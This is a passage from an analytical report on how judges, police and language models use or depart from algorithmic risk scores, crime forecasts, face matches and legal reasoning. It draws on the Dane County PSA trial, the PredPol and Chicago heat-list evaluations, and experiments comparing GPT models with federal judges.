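In the first explanation, the judge sorted a mixed group into safer and riskier people. In the second, everyone was safer than the tool predicted, and her choices did not separate safer people from riskier ones. Researchers can observe only the first row because nobody learns whether a detained person would have missed court, which is called the selective labels problem. They can sometimes tell the explanations apart if the court assigns cases at random and another judge releases nearly everyone with this score. If about 40% of that judge's defendants miss court, the tool was right about the group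 and the first judge had identified its safer members. But few judges are that lenient with people whom a tool rates as risky.

The comparison is also harder to interpret if the judge released the 200 under supervision, because the supervision may explain why so many of them came back. Even a low rate of missed hearings doesn't settle whether she should have released them, because that also depends on how bad a needless detention is compared with a missed hearing.

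### The trial in Dane County

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by randomly choosing which cases come with a score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, report early results from what they believe was the first randomized trial of a risk assessment instrument in a working court. The trial ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

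A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. The judge got a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. It showed the scores, a recommendation, and the criminal history and age used to calculate the scores. Only the clerk knew which number was coming next, so prosecutors couldn't choose a case's group. In both groups the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes told her about the defendant's job, family or record. She then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which, like Harris County's personal bond, costs nothing up front.

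Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how to compare errors in the two groups even though some outcomes are missing, since nobody can know how many of the people who had to post cash would have returned without it. Because the groups were formed at random, the total number of people who would return on a signature bond should be about the same in each. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 defendants, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of the people who would return when she has no score, and to 620 when she has one. The score must then have spared 20 people an unnecessary demand for cash, whatever the total is.

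Both analyses cover 1,891 people and count only each person's first arrest in the study. The percentages below come from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published.

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, where the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail, where the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
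| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% |

The counts show that decisions matched the PSA's recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge received it and 70% of the time when the judge did not. Showing the judge the PSA raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that is the figure for cases in which the judge did not see it.

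This small shift did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in total errors, in unnecessary demands for cash, or in signature bonds for people who then missed court or were accused of a new crime. They also found no good evidence that seeing the score helped the judge choose which recommendations to reject, either in cases where the PSA recommended cash or in cases where it did not.

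These analyses use interim data, but the final report had much the same result. *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues) found that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations, without corresponding changes in new crime, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

The trial is strong evidence about one court, but it may not apply to others. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that "the same human judge" made decisions in both groups, while the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* describes court commissioners, in the plural, who could use the PSA but didn't have to follow it. Either way, the trial included 1,891 defendants but not a large sample of judges. Other judges might have ignored the PSA completely or relied on it far more.

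The trial could also have missed a modest benefit. A rough calculation suggests that, with groups of this size, it could easily have failed to detect a change of up to about four percentage points in the rate of missed hearings. New violent crime was much rarer, at about 6% of cases, so the trial provides less evidence about it. A judge who sees the scores in half her cases may start to apply the same logic in the other half, which would hide some of the effect. Imai and colleagues checked whether the assignment of earlier cases influenced later decisions and found evidence that it did not, but this check might not detect slow learning.

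Imai and colleagues found that the PSA seemed to make decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk, and harsher for men at risk of committing new violence. This would widen an existing gap, since the judge was already less likely to demand cash from women than from men with the same estimated risk. But only about a fifth of the defendants were women, and the researchers describe most of these results as suggestive. They found no significant effect on racial differences.

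### When the judge should ignore the tool

One reason the PSA didn't help may be that its recommendations were worse than the decisions the judge was already making. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge demanded it in about 25%. The PSA also had a higher false positive rate for new offences than the judge.

How the PSA compares with an unaided judge depends on how one weighs an unnecessary demand for cash against a missed hearing or a new violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly better if an unnecessary demand is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For new violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below those ratios, they couldn't tell which was better. They tried ratios from 0.01 to 100 and never found the PSA clearly better.

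They also estimated when the court should show the judge a recommendation. With new crime as the outcome, they estimated that it should do so only when the other two scores were fairly high and the violence flag was present. Even this policy would have prevented only about one error per hundred cases.

None of this contradicts the New York simulation, which tested a far more complex algorithm trained on New York cases. Dane County's recommendation also depended on the local table that turned scores into advice. A more lenient table might have produced better results with the same scores.

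### The few judges who beat the algorithm

An average for a whole court can hide large differences between judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2025) looks for these differences among 62 bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. The court assigned cases in a way that made it reasonable to treat the judges' defendants as similar, so the researchers could compare misconduct among the people each judge released with the misconduct they would have expected if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release.

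About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10%, or roughly six judges, did better than the algorithm. These results partly support both sides. Judges as a group added more noise than information, as Meehl's followers would predict, but some judges were able to use private information to improve on the algorithm.

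One or two of the 62 judges might have looked good by luck, so it matters whether the better ones decided cases differently. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the researchers collected more details from case reports, including aggravating circumstances, homelessness, out-of-state addresses and the recommendation of a pretrial officer. These details helped a program predict the decisions of the better judges, but not those of the others. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of whether someone will get into trouble.

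An out-of-state address turns out to be a poor reason for departing from the formula. It seems relevant, much like the broken leg in Meehl's example, since the defendant could go home and not come back. A judge can't easily learn from experience that it is a poor reason, because she never finds out what the people she jailed would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence on what separates the two groups suggestive, because the study covered so few judges.

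The study also makes it harder to separate private information from recorded facts, because the aggravating circumstances were in the case reports even though the algorithm did not use them. Court staff could enter them in the database, and a new formula could weigh them. Supporters of formulas might then say that the best judges had shown how to improve the algorithm. Critics could reply that somebody still has to read the report and decide what counts as aggravating, and that the database will have no field for the next unusual fact.

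### Kentucky and Virginia

Randomized trials are rare, so most evidence comes from places that introduced a tool for everyone. These studies cover many more judges and often many more years, but researchers have to separate the tool's effect from whatever else changed.

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. It also made release without money bail the default for defendants rated low or moderate risk, unless the judge gave a reason to do otherwise. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and new crime before trial also rose. These results fell far short of the simulated gains in New York.

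Alex Albright studied the same reform in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019). She found that judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate risk level. Judges in counties with larger white populations also responded more strongly to the new default, which widened the racial gap across the state. This difference between counties helps explain why Stevenson, who adjusted for different regional trends, found that the tool had no effect on racial disparities in detention. A gap between counties can grow even if every judge treats similar defendants alike, although Albright's first result suggests that some judges did not.

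Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated full compliance with Virginia's sentencing tool and also examined how judges used it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But judges often departed from the tool's advice, and its influence declined over time.

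Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when Virginia's judges would deviate from the recommendation. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias against members of another group may explain the racial difference.

These departures can reflect a judge's view of blame rather than an error in prediction. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score, but many judges think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. A judge who gives the younger man a lighter sentence may agree with the tool about his risk and still think he deserves less punishment. Her decision would look like noise in a study of reoffending, even though she applied a consistent view of justice. Race is different because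 no legitimate aim of sentencing justifies giving a defendant a longer sentence for being Black.

Older research seems more encouraging at first. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues (2019) combined 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a risk assessment tool than without one (odds ratio 0.63). If 30% of defendants would otherwise have been jailed, this would reduce the share to about 21%. The odds of reoffending were 15% lower (odds ratio 0.85). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but a fall from 30% to 21% would matter a great deal to the people affected.

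More than half of the studies behind this result had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. A county that adopts a risk tool may also hire pretrial staff, send reminders or tell judges to jail fewer people, and a comparison of the years before and after can't separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the tool. Kentucky's law, for example, introduced a new default along with its mandatory score. Spencer Lawson and colleagues (2024) later reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that such tools affect racial groups differently, but they also found that good studies were scarce.

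### Predictions in the laboratory

Court records show what judges decided but rarely what they predicted. In experiments, researchers can ask for predictions directly. They usually recruit members of the public online, show them a short description of a defendant, and ask how likely he is to reoffend. Many researchers pay participants according to the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if he reoffends, 0 if he doesn't). If the defendant reoffends, a participant who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and one who said 30% scores 0.49. Lower scores are better and earn more.

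In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that people with no legal training could predict recidivism about as well as COMPAS. Their pooled answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Critics of risk tools often cite this result because it makes an expensive product look no better than a group of untrained people. However, in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found that people often did considerably worse than the algorithms.

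Much of the disagreement comes from whether participants got feedback. Dressel and Farid told participants after each case whether they had been right, which soon shows people how common reoffending is in the sample and lets them adjust their answers. When Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback, accuracy fell. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that Dressel and Farid's participants probably did well because of the unrealistic feedback. A judge who releases someone may not learn what happened for months, if at all.

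In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how an algorithm's advice affects people's predictions about defendants. They showed the algorithm's prediction to some participants and not to others. Participants who saw it were more accurate than those who didn't, but less accurate than the algorithm itself. The advice reduced false positive rates for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants depended on their race.

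The participants in these experiments see much the same recorded facts as the algorithm and nothing else, so when they depart from a well-made prediction, they can do little except add noise. Green and Chen show that people can damage good advice, but their experiment couldn't have shown a judge making good use of what she heard in court. It therefore doesn't establish that human discretion only makes a good algorithm worse.

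Laboratory experiments also leave out much of the noise that judges face. Sharad Goel and colleagues (2021) point out that participants see a short list of relevant facts, while a judge must work through police reports, victims' statements and clinical notes of uneven quality. Seeing only useful facts makes participants perform better than they would in court, but losing private information may make them perform worse. Nobody knows how far these two effects cancel out.

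Another experiment, by Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi (2019), helps explain the results in Dane County. Participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Some had presumably already given the same answer as the algorithm. Others seem to have stuck with their first answer, which is roughly what the Dane County figures suggest the judge did.

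### Do judges defer to the machine?

Many critics worry that judges will override the tool too rarely. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. Završnik argues that officials find it extremely hard to reject a high-tech tool's recommendation, and that people tend to rate automated advice favourably even when they know it may be wrong. He therefore puts little trust in a judge's formal freedom to depart from a score. Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on that freedom when it approved the use of COMPAS in the *Loomis* case.

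Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign of automation bias in criminal courts, and say the evidence should ease lawyers' fears about it. Studies in Dane County and Virginia, and another by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that judges often overrode the tools' recommendations. In Virginia and Kentucky, the tools' influence declined over time. If judges had been growing dependent on them, it should have increased.

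Frequent overrides should ease concerns about automation bias somewhat, but they don't rule it out. A judge could reject a quarter of all recommendations because of irrelevant details and still accept the ones that were plainly wrong. To detect automation bias, researchers need to know whether the judge followed advice that the rest of the case file should have led her to reject.

The Dane County figures are a partial test, because the PSA was often too harsh. When it recommended cash bail, the judge demanded cash in 52% of cases if she had seen the recommendation and in 43% if she had not. Some of those extra demands may have been due to automation bias. But when the PSA recommended a signature bond, seeing the recommendation made her less likely to demand cash. Overall, unnecessary demands did not rise significantly, so any harm from following bad advice was too small for the trial to detect.

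In Dane County, the judge was more willing to override the tool to be lenient than to be harsh. She rejected 48% of its recommendations for cash bail, but only 11% of its recommendations for a signature bond. A related fear is that judges will do the opposite, because newspapers can print the score if a judge releases someone whom a tool rated as dangerous and that person then attacks somebody. At least in this court, the prospect of blame didn't stop the judge from being more lenient than the tool.

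Both Završnik and the reviewers generalise beyond what anyone has tested. The field studies mostly concern simple American scores, which judges could easily regard as a summary of a record they had already read. A judge may find it harder to disagree with a program that produces several pages of fluent reasons. Research in other fields suggests that automation bias depends on workload and on how a person likes to think, but the trial did not vary how many cases the judge heard. A commissioner with 60 hearings in a morning might follow recommendations that she would question on a quiet day.

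Experience of deciding cases without a score could also affect how judges use one. Many judges in Kentucky and Virginia had worked without a score before the tool was introduced, so they had old habits to return to. A judge who has seen a score on every file since her first day may have no independent sense of the right decision. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of judges written cases in which the score is wrong for a reason that appears in the file, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name, and counting how many in each group notice.

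## Police officers who are given a forecast or a face match

Researchers can count how often judges override a risk score, but they often have no way to count the times a patrol officer drives past a street that a forecast has marked.

An officer may have only seconds to decide whether to stop someone, and no lawyer is there to argue the other side. If she lets a man off with a warning, he has little reason to complain and no judge hears about it. In 1960 the legal scholar Joseph Goldstein called such choices "low-visibility decisions." They also shape the crime records used to make forecasts. If a judge later examines an arrest, the hearing concerns the evidence against the defendant, and probably not the software that sent a patrol car to his street. Human control of police software therefore depends heavily on how officers use its output when nobody is checking.

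### An algorithm against crime analysts

The Los Angeles field trial, whose arrest data were described earlier, also tested whether an algorithm could do a police analyst's job. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports the results, along with those of a smaller test in Kent, England.

The algorithm is based on a model of earthquakes, in which each shock raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. It divides the map into boxes 150 metres wide and estimates a rate for each one:

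expected crimes per day = background rate + Σ θω e^(−ωt)

The sum covers the past crimes in the box, and t is the number of days since each. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is how fast the effect fades. Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.2. A burglary doubles the rate to 0.04, and half the increase is gone after three and a half days. The program updated its estimates every day from the past year's crimes and marked the 20 boxes with the highest rates.

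The analysts placed the same number of boxes and could use any information they liked. The Kent analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task, mostly studying where prolific offenders lived and worked. The Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours, mostly studying maps of the past week's crimes. To compare accuracy fairly, the researchers counted crimes in boxes that officers had not been told to patrol.

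| Share of target crimes inside the boxes | Algorithm | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest Division, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts did, partly, it seems, because its boxes moved less. In Southwest Division, 97% of its boxes were in the same place the next day, compared with 27% of the analyst's. The Los Angeles analysts tended to move their boxes to where the latest crimes had been, much as New York's bail judges gave too much weight to the current charge. Depending on the area, between 8% and 19% of the analysts' boxes were in places that had no crime during the experiment.

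Still, about 95% of Southwest's burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars happened outside the algorithm's boxes. The published counts also imply that only about one box in a hundred had such a crime during its 12-hour shift, so an officer who followed the map would almost always have found none.

### Whether the patrols reduced crime

The evidence on crime reduction comes only from Los Angeles and is much weaker. Officers there received a map, were told to "get in the box" when they had time, and chose what to do on arrival. Mohler and colleagues estimate that every 1,000 minutes of patrol in the algorithm's boxes was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, that comes to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, or 7.4%, which they project would save Los Angeles about $17 million a year. The estimate for the analysts' boxes was about half as large and not statistically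 distinguishable from zero.

The 7.4% reduction is relative to having no directed patrols. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews programmes, presents it as a reduction relative to the analysts' patrols, which the trial did not show. The estimates were 0.98 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes for the algorithm and 0.47 for the analysts, a difference of 0.51. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the published figures, is roughly 0.67, so chance could easily explain it.

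The 7.4% may also not be an effect of the patrols, because the researchers randomised whose boxes officers received but not how long officers spent in them. Officers have less spare time to patrol boxes on a night with many burglaries, so crime would tend to be lower when patrol time was higher even if the patrols deterred nobody.

A simpler comparison is between days randomly assigned the algorithm's map and days assigned the analyst's. In Foothill Division, police recorded 5.6 target crimes a day with either map. In North Hollywood, they recorded 8.7 a day with the algorithm's map and 8.9 with the analyst's. (The published count for Southwest leaves out some of the analyst's shifts.) The algorithm may have prevented slightly more crime than the analysts did, but a difference that small would be hard to detect in a trial of this size.

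Readers also have reason to want an independent test. Of the paper's seven authors, Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham co-founded PredPol, three others sat on its advisory board, and two worked for the police forces in the trial. The paper discloses the company ties, and its tables are detailed enough for outsiders to make the calculations above. An earlier experiment that Priscillia Hunt and colleagues published in 2014 used a different forecasting method and found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary hot spot policing.

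The researchers decided that collecting detailed activity logs was not feasible, so they recorded only when officers entered and left the boxes, not what officers did inside. Even those records show how much freedom officers had. Some patrol units in Southwest spent nearly 10,000 minutes in the boxes over the trial, and others spent fewer than 1,000.

### What British police said about forecasts

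Kent Police later let its PredPol licence lapse, although the algorithm had outperformed the force's own analyst. Sandhu and Fussey (2020) mention this in *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, which helps explain why officers might not want such software. They interviewed 40 members of four British police organisations in 2017 and 2019, including patrol officers, detectives, data analysts and people developing the tools.

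A chief inspector who was helping to build a forecasting app was the most enthusiastic. He imagined officers working like Uber drivers, with a phone directing them to a hot spot and giving them a task, such as 20 minutes on foot. He complained that officers like to drive towards city centres on the main roads and so miss hot spots in the side streets. He expected resistance, so he proposed giving officers points for each hot spot they visited.

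Many officers who had used forecasts were unimpressed. They said they already knew what the software predicted, for example that shops get shoplifters. A detective inspector who had tried a tool for domestic violence said it picked out the households she would have picked herself. Some officers planned to switch the software off. Others said they would leave it running to satisfy their managers but rarely act on its forecasts.

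The complaint that forecasts are obvious is only partly convincing. In the Los Angeles and Kent tests, only 9% to 14% of the algorithm's boxes coincided with the analysts' boxes, so even people whose job was to study local crime did not already know where the algorithm's boxes would be. An officer may know that an estate has a lot of burglaries without knowing which block is most at risk. She may also know where the risk is and still not go there, which was the chief inspector's point about side streets. But when a forecast is right about one box in a hundred, an officer sees very little that would lead her to trust it.

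Officers' second objection was bias. One said that a program trained on stop-and-search records would point police towards young Black men, because police already stop them disproportionately. Another described the feedback loop as "hotspots get hotter". These officers understood the problem as well as many academic critics do. But their usual remedy was to leave the final decision to officers, whose decisions about whom to stop had skewed the records. An officer who knows a neighbourhood may spot a bad forecast, but officers' choices won't necessarily be fairer on average.

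Sandhu and Fussey report what people said they did or would do. They also attended police meetings and workshops, but in the paper they neither analyse those observations nor report how often anyone followed a forecast. Officers may exaggerate their independence to an interviewer, just as judges say they weigh more factors than they do.

### Chicago's list

A forecast about a place leaves an officer to decide whom to look at, but Chicago gave its police a list of names. The first version, in 2013, was meant to predict who would become a murder victim. It was based only on whether someone had been arrested alongside a person who was later murdered, or alongside an associate of such a person. The department later scored people on many facts.

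Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated that version for the research organisation RAND in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). Headquarters staff reviewed the scores and sent 426 names to the commanders of the city's 22 police districts. The commanders were supposed to prevent violence involving these people, but headquarters gave them almost no guidance on how.

The researchers interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer to their superiors for crime figures. More than two-thirds of the presentations never mentioned the list. Fewer than one in five led to any discussion and advice, and one piece of advice was to look for ways to detain listed people for longer. Most districts told officers only to contact listed people, either at home or when they happened to see them. Only one district had a formal scheme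 of warning letters and visits, with a charity worker who could offer services.

Listed people were more likely to have recorded contact with the police. To see whether anything else changed, Saunders and colleagues compared them with similar people who were not on the list. Such people existed because the headquarters review had left out some people with high scores, and because the score needed to reach a district's top 20 varied between districts.

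Being on the list had no detectable effect on a person's chance of being shot or killed. Murders in the city fell after the list came out, but the decline had evidently begun earlier. When the researchers tested each of the six previous months as the programme's start date, they found a fall at least as large every time.

Part of the difficulty was that murder is rare even among people at high risk. Three of the 426 people on the list were killed within a year, a rate of 0.7%. That is 233 times the rate for residents without a criminal record, but the other 402 of the city's 405 murder victims were not on the list. Even if every officer had complied fully, the total could not have fallen much.

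However, people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group, and the standard error gives a range of about 1.2 to 6.7. Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely that police attention had provoked violence, but they couldn't rule it out, partly because the date of the shooting was missing for four of the nine arrests among listed people.

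The police department offered another explanation, which was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, officers who had mostly neglected the list as a way to protect likely victims were treating the people on it as likely shooters. This may have helped solve crimes, as the researchers say, but it would also have created a feedback loop in which each arrest made the list look more accurate than it was.

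Chicago's police replied that RAND had tested a very early version and that version 5 was much better, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The developers claimed that 29% of the 400 people a later version ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a far better forecast, but officers would still need to know how to act on it.

### Robert McDaniel

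Robert McDaniel was 22 when police came to his home on Chicago's West Side in the summer of 2013. He had been arrested for marijuana offences and street gambling, but never for violence. Gorner reported at the time, in *Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence*, that the district commander had politely told McDaniel to commit no more crimes or face the consequences.

The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) gives McDaniel's account of what followed. His visitors said an algorithm had predicted that he would be involved in a shooting, but not whether he would be the shooter or the victim. A social worker offered help with finding a job or with mental health care, while the police said they would be watching him, so the visit treated him as both a possible victim and a possible killer. A police commander interviewed the year after the visit was less ambivalent about people on the list, saying,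 "If you end up on that list, there's a reason you're there."

McDaniel says that officers began to hang around the shop where he worked and to question his managers. One day they had the owner open the safe, found a small amount of marijuana, and charged McDaniel with possession. He says he didn't contest the charge because he couldn't afford to.

McDaniel's neighbours had seen police visit him and leave without arresting him, and some concluded that he was an informant. When he explained that a computer had picked him, they only became more suspicious. After a film crew came to interview him for a documentary, a man in a passing car shot him in the knee. He says someone connected to the gunman later told him that people didn't believe his story. He thinks the list, which was supposed to prevent shootings, caused this one.

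The Verge could not confirm the details of the shooting from police records, and McDaniel didn't remember the date. Even if every detail is right, nobody can know whether someone would have shot him anyway. The evaluation neither supports nor refutes his story, because it followed people for only a year and could detect only an effect on the group as a whole. It also didn't measure how a police visit affects someone's standing with his neighbours.

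His case shows more clearly how little a person can do about such a forecast. Saunders and colleagues discuss a 1987 argument by the legal scholar Michael Tonry that prediction is less troubling in policing than elsewhere in criminal justice, partly because an impartial judge will review what the police have done before anyone is punished. But they point out that no judge had reviewed the use of forecasts to single people out for police attention. If McDaniel had fought the marijuana charge, the court would have asked whose marijuana it was, but it would have had no obvious reason to ask whether he belonged on the list.

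### When the output is a face

Officers seem to have had little use for forecasts that only identified a familiar place or person as risky, and more use for Chicago's list when they had a shooting to solve. Detectives also use face matching to solve a crime, when they have a picture of a suspect and want a name. But a detective has less to check the result against than a patrol officer, who can compare a crime map with what she knows about the area. The detective may never have met the person the software picked out, and can see only that the two faces look alike, which is why the software picked that photograph.

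Automation bias is therefore a more plausible danger with face matches than with crime maps. The studies of forecasts can't show how common it is with face matches, but an example shows why it would matter. Suppose a program compares a shop camera's picture of a thief with a million stored photographs, and wrongly accepts a stranger once in every 100,000 comparisons. It will return about ten strangers. If the thief's photograph is in the collection for half of such searches, and the program always finds it when it's there, only about one in 21 of the names returned will be the thief's. A detective who has heard that the program is 99.999% accurate could easily think that any name it returns is almost certainly the right one.

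Suppose one of the ten strangers, Leo, was at work across town. Several people could still prevent his arrest.

| Stage | What someone could do | Why the mistake might survive |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the picture | Reject it as too blurred to search | The police have no other lead |
| Reviewing the results | Report that no face is close enough | Leo looks more like the thief than the other nine do |
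| Investigating Leo | Find out where he was that day | The detective thinks the software has settled who the thief is |
| Showing photographs to a witness | Leave Leo out until other evidence points to him | The witness picks Leo, which looks like confirmation |
| Applying for a warrant | Ask how the police got Leo's name | The application mentions only the witness |

The witness is the easiest safeguard to overrate. If the shop assistant picks Leo from six photographs, that may not be independent evidence against him. Leo is among the six only because he resembles the thief, and the assistant may be responding to the same resemblance. The software and the witness are then likely to make the same mistake, just as a judge and a formula may when both rely on the same arrest record. Checking where Leo was that day would provide separate evidence, because the answer doesn't depend on his face.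 A rule like the FBI's, which forbids treating a match as the only proof of identity, would do little to protect Leo if an identification from his photograph could count as the other proof.

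## Language models as judges and the claim to a human judge

A detective who receives a face match still has to work out what it means for the case. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, can attempt that part too. It can take in a case file, apply a legal rule to the facts and write out reasons for a ruling. Given a letter from the hospital, it could conclude that Tom had a good excuse for missing his hearing, whereas the PSA can only turn the missed hearing into points.

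A language model can work directly on a person's story, which critics say databases lose. But its rulings are harder to check than forecasts. Court records will eventually show whether a defendant came back to court, but no later event will show whether an excuse was good enough. Researchers have therefore given models and human judges the same cases, which shows how their decisions differ but not always whose are better.

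### A war crimes appeal

The best-known comparison of language models with human judges began as an experiment on US federal judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave the judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. The researchers wrote briefs that focused on one easily understood legal question. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic, and whether a precedent, meaning an earlier ruling on the same question, supported the lower court's decision or went against it. Each judge saw one of the four versions.

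The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% (apparently percentage points) between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

The experiment had 31 judges, so about 15 saw each defendant. By a rough calculation, the true gap could be anywhere between 10 and 80 points. The precedent was deliberately weak, and an experiment this small could easily have missed an effect of 30 points. The experiment is fairly good evidence that sympathy swayed the judges, but poor evidence that they ignore precedent.

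Spamann and Klöhn (2024) also gave the case to 91 students from elite American law schools and report the opposite result in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* The students' decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on the defendant.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, the model followed precedent and ignored sympathy. The researchers then tried to make it behave more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

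That last detail comes from Posner and Saran (2025), *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that another language model, Claude, drafted and the two researchers lightly edited. The summary attributes the model's rigidity to its architecture, but a few failed prompts can't establish the cause, and training could explain it just as well.

### Which state's law applies

Posner and Saran's second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, was about which state's law a court should apply to a car accident. Suppose two people who live in Nebraska have an accident in Kansas, and one sues the other in a third state. The court there must choose between Kansas law and Nebraska law. A Wyoming court follows a fixed rule and applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a flexible standard that favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute,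 which the researchers took to be Nebraska, where both people live.

The case also varied in where the accident happened and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French account of the study. An earlier team had given the case to 61 federal judges. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports the share of decisions that followed the law.

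| Who decided | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would score near 50%, the same as tossing a coin, because that law gives the right answer in Wyoming and the wrong one in South Dakota. Spamann and Klerman (2023), who ran the original experiment, report in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* that judges who were supposed to use the flexible standard tended to decide by the accident rule instead. They also leaned somewhat towards plaintiffs. Both tendencies are shared habits rather than random variation. However, the judges were less predictable than the researchers expected, even when the rule seemed clear.

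The judges in this experiment did not favour the more sympathetic party, so the war crimes result may not apply to other kinds of cases.

People can also disagree about what counts as an error. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law, but they accept that a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives her, so Wyoming's fixed rule is the cleaner test. The published experiment may also have been in GPT-5's training data, although it could have been in GPT-4.1's too, and GPT-4.1 still scored 50%. OpenAI released the two models about four months apart, so failures on this sort of question may not last long.

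### Is it good to follow the rule every time?

Supporters of automation can read both experiments as a success for the models. A large part of the argument against unaided human judgement is that judges decide like cases differently, and the best models in these experiments did not. Two people who have the same accident should be subject to the same law. If sympathy has no bearing on a legal question, a judge who is swayed by it has made a mistake, and the defendant won't discover that mistake by reading the judge's reasons.

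Posner and Saran lean toward human judges. They write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, *Cyber-U*, 2025). Their evidence is that the model resembles the law students. Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" in an April 2026 lecture reported by UChicago News.

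This inference is weaker than it sounds, because experienced judges are presumably better than students at running a trial or noticing that a witness is lying, but not necessarily at everything on which the two groups differ. Spamann and Klöhn describe the effect of sympathy as bias. Anyone who counts it as wisdom would have to explain why a likeable defendant deserves a different answer to the same legal question.

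The law itself often requires a judge to consider someone's circumstances. If a rule excuses a missed hearing for "good cause", a judge who considers Tom's mother is applying the rule, and a strictly formalist model could do the same. The two readings differ only when a rule has no exception and produces a result that seems unjust.

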